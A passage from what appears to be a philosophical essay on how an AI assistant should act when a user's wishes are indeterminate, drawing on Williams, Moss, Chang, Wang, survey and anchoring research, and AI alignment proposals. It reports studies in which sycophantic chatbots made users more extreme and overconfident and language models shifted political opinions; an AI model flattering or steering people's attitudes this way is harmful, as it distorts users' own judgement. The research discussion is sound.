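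In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams looks for advice that people can follow in such cases. Suppose a man remembers exactly what he said to Mary at a party, but it was a borderline case of promising to vote for her. If he promised, he ought to vote for her. Otherwise, he ought to vote for Fred, who has better policies. Williams examines three kinds of theory about what the man should do.

One kind treats his position as ordinary uncertainty about whether he promised, which would let him weigh the possibilities. This has the advantage of using theories of uncertainty, which we need anyway. But it is odd to wonder whether one promised, or to look for more evidence, when one already knows there is no fact to discover. Williams also notes that averaging fails the small-improvement test, and equal weighting fails it with Ines, who was as divided over $505,000 as over $500,000.

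Another kind of theory gives up classical logic. If indeterminate statements are neither true nor false, "sell if Ines wants to" and "sell if it is true that Ines wants to" are different instructions. When it is indeterminate whether she wants to, the first leaves it indeterminate whether the assistant should sell, but under the second the assistant should not sell, because it isn't true that she wants to. A designer could therefore use the second wording to keep the vagueness of "wants" out of the decision, but the result depends on the theory of vagueness. On theories that count indeterminate statements as both true and false, the assistant should sell under the second instruction. It would be safer to write "sell only if she clearly wants to", which gives the intended result on any of these theories.

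Wording can't remove every borderline case, since "permissible" has them too. Williams thinks that theories with degrees of truth handle these cases best among nonclassical theories, because they allow the rule that people should choose the act that is permissible to the highest degree. If selling were permissible to degree 0.6 and declining to degree 0.4, the assistant would always sell under this rule, whereas under Randomize it would sell with probability 0.6.

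The last theory is again mind-making, which allows any act that isn't determinately impermissible, so the man may vote for either Mary or Fred. Williams justifies this by asking who could criticise him. A critic who blames him for voting for Mary must say that he made no promise, which takes a side on an indeterminate question. A critic who stays neutral on that question can't say that he did wrong. Williams compares this immunity to decriminalising an act without making it legal.

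Williams adds that people are right to feel uneasy about such choices, because a slightly different arbitrary decision would have led them to do what they now think is wrong. Good people therefore avoid such choices when they can. Someone who has promised to bring a friend something blue, and has a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork, should bring the spoon, because bringing the fork isn't a reliable way to keep the promise. Similarly, if the buyer would extend the offer for free and Ines would settle the matter in the meantime, extending would be at least as good as any other option in both columns. So the assistant should try to get a free extension before it considers selling or refusing.

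### Changing one's mind

The philosopher Sarah Moss disagrees with Williams about whether past choices should restrict later ones. She defends a time-slice view, on which what a person can rationally do now depends only on her present state of mind. Two people in the same state of mind today may rationally do the same things, even if only one of them invested yesterday. On Moss's account, a person with imprecise probabilities acts on the exact probabilities she identifies with at the time, and she can identify with different ones later. Someone in a moral dilemma may similarly identify with one of the values at stake.

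When Ines first put the house on the market, she did something that made sense only if she wanted to sell. On Williams's rule, this eliminated the sharpenings on which she doesn't want to sell, so she shouldn't have withdrawn the house. She listed and withdrew it three times, which cost money, and she would have been better off in both columns if she had never listed it. On Moss's view, each decision could still have been rational when she made it, because she had changed her mind.

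Both views have some force. Someone who keeps paying to undo her own decisions has a problem that Moss's account does little to help us identify. But in *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams describes making up one's mind as a resolution to act on the same sharpenings on any future occasion. It is reasonable to hold Alpha to a contract he signed a few minutes ago, but it would be harsh to tell Ines that she must sell because she once called an estate agent.

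### Acting only where wishes agree

In a 2004 essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more cautious rule for a very powerful AI system. The system would work out roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and would act only where these wishes agreed. He called this humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Yudkowsky also discussed how one person's wishes might not give clear guidance. For example, someone might not want a banana if she got one, but complain if she didn't. Ines, who puts her house up for sale and is relieved when buyers drop out, is in a similar position.

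We can read Yudkowsky's proposal as an early unanimity rule and apply it to sharpenings, though he didn't put it in those terms. Caprice permits an act that is best on at least one sharpening. A unanimity rule permits the system to intervene only if, on every sharpening, intervening is better than doing nothing. It lets the assistant pay Ines's property tax, since she wants that on every sharpening of her attitude. It stops the assistant from accepting the $500,000 offer, because selling is worse than doing nothing if she doesn't want to sell.

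The rule is attractive for a system that could do great damage by acting on a mistaken view of what people want. Its drawback is that doing nothing has effects too. If the assistant doesn't reply, the offer lapses and Ines gets the payoffs for declining, −6 or +5. The rule also prevents the assistant from paying for an extension, because extending is 2 points worse than declining in the second column, although it is 14 points better in the first. And the outcome depends on the default. If Ines had entered the house in an auction that would sell it automatically unless she withdrew it, the same rule would let the sale go ahead, even though her attitude was the same.

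Yudkowsky wanted a system to need less agreement to prevent something that people would regret than to steer them towards a particular future. This might help with the auction, if withdrawing the house counts as preventing a loss. But if Ines does want to sell, withdrawing it causes a loss, so the designer still has to decide which outcome counts as the loss.

### Choosing for someone else

Williams's and Rinard's theories concern people who act on their own beliefs and desires. Extending them to an assistant that acts on Ines's desires is an inference, and some of their results apply to that case better than others.

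The comparisons in the tables carry over most easily. If the payoffs measure how good each outcome is for Ines, extending isn't the best option in either column, whoever makes the choice. The warning about sequences of choices should carry over too, because an assistant that pays to list the house in March and to withdraw it in April wastes her money however we interpret what she wants.

Mind-making works poorly when an assistant acts for someone else. When Alpha decides to invest, he makes up his own mind, and his later choices can follow from that. If the assistant decides to treat Ines as wanting to sell, it has only sharpened its description of her, and she is as divided as before. The figures of +8 and +3 for extending depend on her later choosing in line with each column, and to predict that, the assistant would need evidence about what she is likely to do. Ruth Chang and others have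 also argued that a person can commit herself to one of two options in a hard choice, and it is doubtful that anyone else could do this for her.

Eliminating sharpenings is also riskier when someone else does it. Suppose the assistant declines one offer at random. If it then applied Williams's rule to its own past choices, it would have to treat Ines as not wanting to sell, and that arbitrary choice would determine its response to every later offer. The assistant would do better to keep a record of its choices to avoid pointless losses, without treating the record as evidence of what she wants.

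Randomize is probably the least suitable of Williams's rules for this purpose. One person who chooses arbitrarily makes one choice, but a company's assistant that served 1,000 people like Ines and used even odds would sell about 500 of their houses. The company's designers would have decided in advance to let a random process settle each sale, which looks more like tossing a coin than choosing arbitrarily. Williams's own theory forbids tossing a coin, because always selling is better on one sharpening and always refusing is better on the other.

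The assistant also doesn't fully share Ines's immunity from criticism. Whichever of them sells her house, a neutral critic can't say that the sale went against her wishes. But if the assistant sells it, the critic can object that the decision wasn't the assistant's to make. The payoffs in the table don't reflect that objection. Extending the offer would avoid it by leaving the decision with Ines, which is a better argument for paying the fee than any that maximin or equal weighting provides.

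## How eliciting an attitude can settle or change it

Suppose Ines's assistant leaves the decision to her and asks whether she wants to accept the offer. If she says yes, she may be reporting a desire she already had. But the question may instead have led her to form that desire, and having said yes, she may feel she ought to go through with it.

Schwitzgebel thinks dispositional stereotypes serve as standards as well as descriptions, so people press one another to fit them. Someone who wants to sell her house should be pleased when a buyer turns up, and if Ines isn't, her friends may feel that she should stop saying she wants to sell. The pressure is weaker when the mismatch is familiar. A driver may know when to turn the wheel to get into her driveway without being able to put it into words, and nobody finds this strange. A woman who has taken her house off the market three times for no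 apparent reason is more likely to be told to make up her mind.

The philosophers Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki go further and argue that the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, which philosophers call folk psychology, regulates minds as well as describing them. McGeer compares it to chess. Players understand each other's moves because they have learned to play by the same rules, not because they have a good theory of how chess players' brains work. Zawidzki uses the word "mindshaping" for practices such as imitation, teaching and the enforcement of norms, which make people more alike and so easier to understand.

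On this view, Ines does more than describe herself when she tells her children that she wants to sell. They may start looking at flats for her, and they will have a reason to complain if she backs out. This gives her a reason to bring her actions, and perhaps her feelings, into line with what she said. An in-between attitude could in this way become definite without anyone having discovered anything. But the pressure doesn't always work. Ines has long said that she wants to sell, and she is still relieved when buyers drop out.

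Most of the relevant experiments concern something narrower than a whole attitude, namely how people's answers to a question change.

### Answers that people put together on the spot

In January 1980 and again in June, interviewers asked roughly 830 Americans how hard their country should try to get along with Russia. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) reports that only about half gave the same answer both times, when about 30 per cent would have done so by chance. Some 13 per cent switched sides, and the others who changed moved into or out of the middle position or "unsure". Some people may have had good reasons to change their minds, and two interviews can't separate this from random variation. But studies with three or five interviews suggest that almost all such instability is random.

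The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no real opinion on the questions surveys ask and choose an answer almost at random to oblige the interviewer. Others replied that people have stable "true attitudes" that vague survey questions measure badly. Zaller and Feldman object that this "measurement error" accounts for half or more of the variation in typical answers, and that nobody has explained what it consists of.

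They propose instead that most people hold a mixture of considerations, meaning reasons for favouring one side or the other. When asked a question, people average the considerations that come to mind, and recent thoughts are more likely to come to mind. In May, one respondent, a teacher, emphatically wanted more government spending because schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because the government had grown too big, and didn't mention schools.

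The teacher took part in a 1987 study with 457 interviews in May and 360 in June. Half the participants answered questions about jobs, government services and aid to black Americans, and then said what had gone through their minds. Between 36 and 48 per cent showed some sign of conflict, depending on the issue. The other half discussed the ideas in each question before answering it, and about 75 per cent showed signs of conflict. Zaller and Feldman designed the second method to bring out thoughts that people already had. It might also have produced some of the conflict, since people who stop to consider both sides can think of new reasons.

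When people explained themselves after answering, the balance of their remarks correlated with their answers at about 0.7 on average, compared with about 0.4 when the remarks came first. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of this difference to coding errors and don't regard the correlations as conclusive by themselves. Some people who had just answered may also have been looking for reasons to support what they had said.

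The order of questions can also have a large effect. In a Cold War experiment, researchers split a sample of Americans in half and asked both halves whether the United States should admit communist reporters. Of those asked this question first, 37 per cent said yes, compared with 73 per cent of those first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters. Slow changes of opinion can't explain the difference, because both halves came from the same sample. Asking about Russia first presumably reminded people of fairness between the two countries, and many then applied it to the question about communist reporters.

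These results are good evidence that people often work out an answer when they need one, but weaker evidence of in-between attitudes. The teacher may have definitely wanted more money for schools and definitely thought the government was too big, just as a dieter can definitely want a dessert and definitely want to avoid it. In that case, only the teacher's overall view about spending was unsettled. Answering did not settle it, since the teacher gave one emphatic answer in May and the opposite one in June. Zaller later acknowledged that the fuller model in his 1992 book leaves out some attitudes that are harder to shape.

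### First answers that govern later ones

An answer can also have a lasting effect. In an experiment reported in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003), researchers showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They asked the students whether they would buy each one for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy something at that price. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95 per cent valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a better wine above an ordinary one.

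Ariely and colleagues explain this combination with an example. A student might be willing to pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one, with no exact price in mind. If someone asks whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary wine, her attitude doesn't determine the answer. Suppose she says yes. The rare wine must then be worth more than $25 to her, and the prices she gives later will be consistent with this. Her first answer works much like a choice under Williams's rule, where a choice eliminates the sharpenings that conflict with it. But Williams's rule is about how people ought to choose, while Ariely and colleagues offer a hypothesis about how people actually behave.

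The researchers tested it with unpleasant noises, which have no market price. For each of three sounds, they asked 44 students whether they would listen to it again for a suggested sum, and then how much they would need to be paid. The suggested sum rose from 10 cents to 50 and then 90 for some students, and fell from 90 to 10 for the others. By the third sound everyone had seen the same three figures, but students who had started with 90 cents still asked for 63 cents on average, compared with 45 cents for those who had started with 10. The first figure mattered more than the latest one, as the hypothesis predicts.

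Interacting with other people doesn't necessarily correct the effect. When 53 students bid against each other in small groups for the chance to be paid to listen to the noise, the bids within each group moved closer together, but the groups that had started with a high figure did not converge with those that had started with a low one.

A suggested figure may change the price people put on something without changing how much they like or dislike it. In another experiment, 90 students first considered a payment based on their social security number. Those with higher numbers then asked for $5.76 on average to listen to the noise, and those with lower numbers asked for $3.55. But when the students ranked the noise among ten other nuisances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, their numbers made no detectable difference. They seem to have had a fairly definite dislike of the noise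 but no definite price for putting up with it. Similarly, Ines might be very clear about what she loves in her house but have no dollar value in mind for it. If the assistant asked whether she would give it up for $600,000, the question could leave her with a figure that she would defend for years.

Sometimes even whether a person likes or dislikes something may be unsettled. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same three researchers, reports studies in which people seemed to have no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, although they had tried a sample of it. The title refers to the boy in Mark Twain's novel who persuades his friends that painting a fence is a treat.

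Later work suggests that the effect on prices is real but smaller than it first seemed. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Maniadis, Levine and Fudenberg, 2012) found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. But a post on the blog Data Colada, *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2013), argued that another team had misread the results of its attempted replication and that they were entirely consistent with the original findings. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies and found a moderate effect overall. People therefore won't necessarily adopt whatever number they see first. Still, consistent answers are not good evidence that a person had a definite attitude before giving the first one.

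### Defending an answer one didn't give

In a 2005 experiment, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 participants pairs of photographs and asked them to choose the more attractive face. In a few cases the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In many of the other cases, they gave reasons for preferring the face they had just turned down. The researchers call this choice blindness.

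In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a similar trick with a questionnaire about moral issues. After 160 participants had rated their agreement with a list of statements, a hidden slip of paper reversed the meaning of two of them. Sixty-nine per cent did not notice at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

Participants who failed to notice a swap hadn't necessarily changed their minds. Some may have had a definite view and forgotten what they wrote, or misread the altered statement. But the group's later studies found that people's attitudes can move towards the answer they wrongly think they gave, in some cases for at least a week. An assistant could have this effect by accident. If it summarised a rambling conversation as "you've decided that you want to sell", Ines might accept the summary and give good reasons for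 it, but those reasons would be poor evidence that the summary was right.

### Letting people decline to choose

Preference learners often require a person to pick one of two options. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, studied how this affects people's answers. They asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, drinking habits and number of young dependents. One group of 60 had to choose a patient in each of 15 cases. Another group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin".

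| | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | not offered |
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

The second group chose the coin in about 30 per cent of cases. In the group that had to choose, the more popular patients received 83 per cent of the votes. They would have received 77 per cent if people who would rather flip a coin chose at random when they had to pick, because half of the 275 coin flips would then go to each patient. Leaving out the coin flips also gives the wrong figure, 89 per cent. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71 per cent of the coin flips would have become votes for the more popular patient.

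The forced answers therefore contained some information, but they didn't show when participants would rather leave the decision to chance. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Participants who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most of those who were allowed to flip a coin preferred to do that. A system that learned only from the forced choices would infer that people think one extra drink a week should decide who gets the kidney.

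A slight advantage didn't lead most people to choose the patient who had it. This resembles the small-improvement test, but it doesn't show that their attitudes were unsettled. Many of them may have held a definite view that such a small difference shouldn't decide who gets treatment, and that tossing a coin would be fairer. Others may not have wanted responsibility for the choice.

A second study, with 132 people in each group, compared several explanations of indecision. According to one, people are indecisive when the options seem about equally good; according to another, when both are very attractive; and according to a third, when each is better in some respect. No explanation fitted everyone. Among the 106 participants who used the coin at least once, the first was the best fit for 29 and the second for 22. The third, which is the closest to Wang's account of hard choices, was the best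 fit for nobody. These counts are rough, because the researchers fitted each model to only 20 answers per person, but they are a good reason not to assume that "I can't choose" always means the same thing. If Ines declined to answer, her assistant would still need to find out why.

### The same question on different days

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people which patient should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the 60 comparisons in each session were repeats, with the patients and their details in a different order. In the larger of two studies, which analysed 52 people, participants were over 99 per cent consistent on cases where nearly everyone agreed. On the three controversial cases, they gave their usual answer 86 to 88 per cent of the time. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer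 to a repeated case.

Carelessness doesn't explain this inconsistency well. In the controversial cases, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds in one case, compared with 9.1 seconds for their usual answer. They were also less consistent when their other choices suggested they would give the two patients similar priority.

The researchers also trained a statistical model on each session and checked how often two models would choose the same patient. Models from different sessions with the same person agreed 80 per cent of the time on average, and models of different people agreed 73 per cent of the time. Much of the apparent inconsistency within a person came from the modelling, because even models trained on answers generated from a perfectly consistent rule agreed only 89 per cent of the time.

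*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated cases between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Systems trained on a person's choices predicted those choices less accurately when they were unstable. For the 153 people whose answers and apparent reasoning both varied most, one common type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than for the most stable group. Errors for these 153 people also tended to increase with time since training.

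About half the participants gradually relied on fewer facts about the patients. They may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, in which case a designer should prefer their earlier answers. Or they may have been learning what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. The second explanation fits a widely held view, described in *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999), that people construct their preferences when a type of choice is new to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that we can't tell from records of choices which explanation is right for a particular person.

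Anyone who wants to infer that an attitude is indeterminate faces the same problem. Suppose three people each see the same comparison 20 times and choose Patient A 17 times. The first definitely prefers A by a small margin and sometimes misjudges close cases. The second had no view at the start, split her first six answers evenly, and then came to prefer A and chose A every time. The third's preference is indeterminate. The order of the answers might identify the second person, because all her choices of Patient B came early, but it wouldn't separate the first from the third. Boerstler and colleagues mention a fourth possibility, that someone has a stable view that the patients are equally deserving and just picks one each time.

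*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) distinguishes preferences between actions from the moral values behind them, and it also matters which of these a question is about. Someone could be firmly committed to treating patients equally and still waver over what equality requires in a given case.

Asking people for their reasons can change their minds. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants changed their view of whether a patient's dependents should count when the interviewer asked them to explain it. Another came to treat a patient's future working hours as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. The participants may have improved their views by thinking about them, but the interviewer would have recorded different views by stopping one question earlier.

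So instability is a reason to investigate further. On Schwitzgebel's account, an investigator would also have to look at the person's feelings and inferences and rule out ordinary excuses, as the investigator did with Ines. None of these studies did this. A stable answer doesn't show that an attitude is definite, either. Ellen would give the same answer about Spanish nouns on most days, and the students with high social security numbers kept asking for high prices.

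### Conversations with AI systems

Survey questions are usually brief, but people can talk to an AI system for hours and return to it the next day. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants and found that conversations with the models shifted people's stated opinions. Training and instructing a model to persuade had more effect than tailoring its arguments to the individual, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

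A system can strengthen a person's existing opinion without arguing for a new one. In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues report three experiments with 3,285 participants. After brief political conversations with a chatbot that agreed with them, people held more extreme views and were more certain of them. Chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect.

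The second result is closer to Ines's case. If she told an agreeable assistant after a trying day with the plumbing that she wanted to sell, it might leave her surer that she did. If she told it after an evening in the garden that she wanted to stay, it might make her surer of that instead. But a certainty rating measures only one part of an attitude. The participants could have become more confident in what they said while their feelings and habits stayed mixed. To find out whether a chatbot had settled an attitude, researchers would need to check whether the person's other dispositions had come to match what the person said, and whether they continued to match.

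### Measuring a system's influence

*Constructive Alignment* proposes to treat the effects of eliciting an attitude as part of what a system does. It describes asking about preferences as an intervention in how they form, and cites evidence that the preferences people express depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. Its mathematical sketch treats the person's preferences and beliefs as part of the world state that a system can change. The sketch also separates the system's action, such as recommending a sale, from the design of the interaction, such as how a question presents the options. Under this proposal, a system would try to improve the person's well-being within five limits.

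| Limit | What a designer would measure | Example for Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | How far her immediate wants, goals, commitments and values recommend different actions | Whether her plan to move conflicts with her wish to keep a family home |
| Reflective endorsement | How dissatisfied she is when she looks back | Whether she regrets the sale a year later |
| Bounded influence | How much and how fast her preferences change, compared with a baseline | Whether she would be as keen to sell if she had used a simpler assistant |
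| Epistemic integrity | Whether factual errors behind her preferences increase | Whether she becomes more mistaken about the price of flats |
| Empowerment | How much control she has over what happens next | Whether she can still choose to sell or to stay |

The paper reports no experiment, and it leaves open how to represent preferences, how to measure the distance between them, how strict each limit should be and what baseline to use. It suggests that a human tutor might be a suitable baseline for an educational system. These gaps are large because the system can't observe a person's preferences directly and has to infer them from the kinds of answers that its questions may have changed.

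The limits also differ in how they apply to in-between attitudes. Conflict lowers inner coherence, so a system could do better on that limit by getting Ines to want one thing, whichever it was. Reflective endorsement might not prevent this, because it measures events against the preferences she ends up with. If the assistant had made her definitely want to sell, she would probably approve of the sale afterward.

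Bounded influence seems the natural protection, but the proposed formula can miss exactly this kind of change. At each time t it compares two averages,

Δ(t) = d(E[θ(t)] with the system, E[θ(t)] with the baseline),

where θ(t) is the person's preference state, E is its expected value and d is a measure of distance. Suppose, as a crude simplification, that 1 stands for definitely wanting to sell, 0 for definitely wanting to stay, and 0.5 for Ines's present mixture. With the baseline she remains at 0.5. A more insistent assistant presses her for a straight answer until she settles, and she is equally likely to end up at 0 or at 1. The expected value is (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 1) = 0.5, so the measured influence is zero, even though the assistant was certain to change her. A designer could avoid this by comparing the whole range of likely outcomes instead of their averages.

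Empowerment suits her case better. The paper says that when a system's estimates of someone's preferences are uncertain, conflicted or unstable, it should give more weight to preserving her options and less to pursuing its best guess. The assistant could do this without first working out whether Ines's mixed answers reflect noise, learning or an in-between attitude. Empowerment would usually favour keeping the house, since she could sell it later more easily than she could buy it back. But the present buyer may be the last to offer $500,000, so even this approach requires some estimate of which options she would miss.

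## Whether an aligned system should refuse to sharpen attitudes

An assistant that can't tell which options Ines would miss might try to leave her attitude as it is. It could refuse to sharpen its description of her, never recording her as wanting to sell or as wanting to stay. It could also refuse to settle the attitude, avoiding saying or doing anything that pushes her either way. A system can do either without the other, and the arguments about them differ.

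### Descriptions that are too precise

A sharpened description can mislead people even when someone has chosen the dividing line carefully. Dougherty (2013), in *Vague Value*, quotes the philosopher Richard Boyd on biological species. A new species develops through populations intermediate between it and its parent species, so some animals do not clearly belong to either. Boyd argues that a classification with exact boundaries would be scientifically misleading because it would hide the variation on which evolution depends. Similarly, if the assistant recorded in its file that Ines wants to sell, a relative who read the entry would expect her to sign as soon as a fair offer came. The entry would leave out the most useful thing anyone knows about her, that she keeps taking the house off the market.

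One reply is that a sharpened description can be presented as a rule rather than a discovery. For example, a government that bans the hunting of one species can say which intermediate animals the ban covers. "Counts as a seller for the purpose of our mailing list" is likewise a true statement about a rule. But such qualifications tend to get lost when information moves between programs. An estate agent's software may have a single box marked "seller", and the next person to read it will take it as a fact about Ines. This is a good reason to keep the rule attached to the entry and to withhold the entry from programs that would drop the rule, but not a reason to avoid sharpening altogether.

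Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, objects that nobody can make a person's values precise without making a value judgement. In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, he discusses the Americans whose answer about communist reporters depended on which question came first. Some of them presumably had firm views on press freedom or national security. Armstrong thinks most had weak views on both, and that it is a mistake to ask what their "real" values were.

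This creates a problem for a powerful system instructed to maximise what people value. If chance events determine people's values, the system can change those values by arranging the events. If nothing determines them, it has no definite goal to pursue. Someone therefore has to choose a safe way to settle the undetermined values, and Armstrong expects there to be more than one. For example, Armstrong asks whether people's behaviour when drunk reveals their true values, and replies, "do you want it to?" Whoever decides whether drunken wishes count will probably be sober at the time. A designer has to make a similar decision about Ines's relief when buyers drop out, which could count as a sign that she wants to stay or as relief at avoiding a month of packing.

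However, keeping values vague also requires a value judgement. A commenter on Armstrong's essay proposed that designers stop trying to make people consistent and instead build systems that present the world in ways people would approve of, incoherence included. The reply was that choosing how to do this amounts to choosing among people's values, and that designers would have to be very specific about any vagueness they wanted to preserve.

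*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) similarly points out that a system has to choose which comparisons to ask about, because there are endlessly many. To find out whether someone values integrity, it might ask her to choose between telling the truth and being kind, but it would pick that question only if it already had some idea of what integrity is. An assistant that asks Ines how much money would make up for losing the garden has likewise assumed that she is torn between money and the garden.

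Refusing to sharpen attitudes also requires a value judgement, so the need for one can't be a reason to refuse. Armstrong's argument better supports the view that designers should state their choices, and it shows why it matters who makes them.

### Acting without describing

Critics of refusal can also point out that the assistant has to respond to the buyer somehow, even if only by staying silent or delaying, and that whichever response it chooses, another would be better for Ines on some reading of what she wants.

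So the assistant can describe Ines's wishes neutrally even though it can't act neutrally. A librarian with one copy of a history of chemistry has to shelve it with either the history books or the chemistry books. If she chooses chemistry, she can still say, correctly, that it is just as much a work of history. The assistant can likewise decline the offer, as it would if Ines wanted to stay, and record that it declined because her wishes were unsettled.

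The designer should still be open about the effect. If a company's assistant turns down every offer in cases like this one, its customers will tend to stay in their houses, just as they would if it had classified them all as wanting to stay.

### Who should draw the line

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) treat many disputes about AI safety as problems of vagueness and ask who should resolve them. Their main example is Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare photographs of members of Congress with publicly available arrest photographs. The test produced false matches, and a disproportionate share of them, 40 per cent, were for people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than the company recommended for such a sensitive task.

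Rekognition has a slider for this threshold, and Amazon gives advice on how to set it for different uses. Dobbe and colleagues think the dispute was about the meaning of "safety" as well as the right setting. Amazon was asking whether the product worked as it had agreed with its customers, while the ACLU was asking whether it protected vulnerable people from harm. Both meanings are reasonable, and more testing wouldn't show which should take priority.

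They want the people whom a system affects to help resolve such questions during its design, training and deployment. Designers should say openly what the system can and can't represent. If objections persist at the design stage, not building it should remain a real option. Once it is in use, people should be able to stop using it ("exit") and to raise objections and get a response ("voice").

A threshold for "wants to sell" would work much like Amazon's slider. A property company that controlled it and earned a commission on each sale would have a reason to set it low. Under Dobbe and colleagues' approach, Ines should be able to see the rule that classifies her, challenge it and switch it off.

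The approach works less well for a conflict within one person. The ACLU could speak for itself, but Ines can challenge a rule only through what she says, and what she says about the house usually favours selling, even though she feels relieved when a buyer drops out. Letting her challenge rules therefore gives some advantage to the sharpening based on what people sincerely say. This advantage seems acceptable, since the alternative is to let a company overrule her by citing her feelings, but designers shouldn't treat the result as neutral.

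### Committing oneself to an option

The arguments so far concern how the assistant describes Ines. Ruth Chang's work on hard choices offers a reason not to settle her attitude for her. Chang holds that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls such options "on a par", because they are in the same neighbourhood of value but differ greatly in kind. In *Hard Choices* (2017), which Dobbe and colleagues quote, she argues that a person whose existing reasons are on a par can create a new one by putting her will behind some feature of an option, or "standing for it". Ines might commit herself to being the person who keeps the family's garden going, and the garden would then give her a reason to stay that it didn't give her before.

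On this view, nobody else can resolve Ines's choice for her. A friend can pay her debts but can't forgive her brother for her, and committing to an option seems more like forgiving than paying. In *Human in the Loop!* (2024), Chang concludes that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for a human.

Wang replies that this would defeat the purpose of many systems, such as self-driving cars. Wang also thinks an arbitrary choice is fine when little depends on it, as when choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but Chang finds something wrong with tossing a coin even then. Wang seems right about small matters, since an assistant that consulted its user about every flavour of ice cream would be exasperating. But both think a coin toss is the wrong way to settle something like the choice Sartre's student faced, and selling a family home is closer to that choice than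 to picking a holiday.

Wang argues separately that AI agents can pick an option in a hard choice but can't yet resolve the choice. To resolve it, in Wang's sense, is to go from having no preference to having one by deliberating, without learning any new facts. Tossing a coin or adding a scoring rule selects an option but leaves the choice as hard as it was. If Sartre's student had deliberated and decided to fight, he would have remade himself in the process. Wang argues that no known technology lets AI agents revise their own objectives as people do. Some systems adjust their own reward functions, but only within learning procedures that people designed for their own purposes. Wang presents the argument as a judgement about present technology, not a proof.

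Even if we can build agents that resolve hard choices, perhaps we shouldn't. An agent that revised its objectives might end up with goals its users don't share, and its decisions would be harder to explain. People may also want to make some trade-offs themselves. On the other hand, random picking breaks the link between an agent's internal states and what it does. If AI agents should ever be accountable for hard choices, which Wang calls a big "if", they would need to do more than pick at random.

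In Ines's case, the objection doesn't depend on this technical limit. Even if a future assistant could deliberate and come to prefer selling her house, the attitude that needs settling would still be hers. The assistant can still help her, since people often commit themselves to something after talking it over with a friend, and the commitment remains their own.

### Whether conflicts of value are borderline cases

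Chang distinguishes options that are on a par from borderline cases, so her view may not cover Ines, whose desire to sell is itself borderline. Williams argues in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* that the two kinds of case should be treated together. Following John Broome, Williams holds that when a person's values conflict, it is indeterminate which option is best.

Suppose someone can give a box of goods to either an arts charity or a charity for homeless people. The arts charity would use it to produce 20 units of artistic value, and the homeless charity would use it to relieve 25 units of suffering. If A is the weight given to artistic value and 1 − A is the weight given to relieving suffering, the two gifts are worth 20A and 25(1 − A). Some weights, such as 0 and 1, are clearly wrong, but perhaps nothing settles which value of A between 0.4 and 0.6 is correct.

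| Weight of the arts | Arts charity | Homelessness charity | Arts charity with a small bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8 | 15 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 10 | 13 |

The bonus doesn't change which charity ranks higher at either weight, so the choice passes the small-improvement test. The calculation resembles Wang's ensemble, which helps a machine detect a conflict of values, but Williams uses the calculation to explain what such a conflict is.

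In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang argued against this kind of explanation. She imagines that Jack has to sort people into a bald pile and a not-bald pile. Herbert is a borderline case, and Jack knows everything about his hair. Jack can put him in either pile and think no more about it, but after a hard choice, people go on wondering whether they chose correctly. Chang calls this a "resolutional remainder", and she takes its absence in Jack's case to show that hard choices aren't borderline cases.

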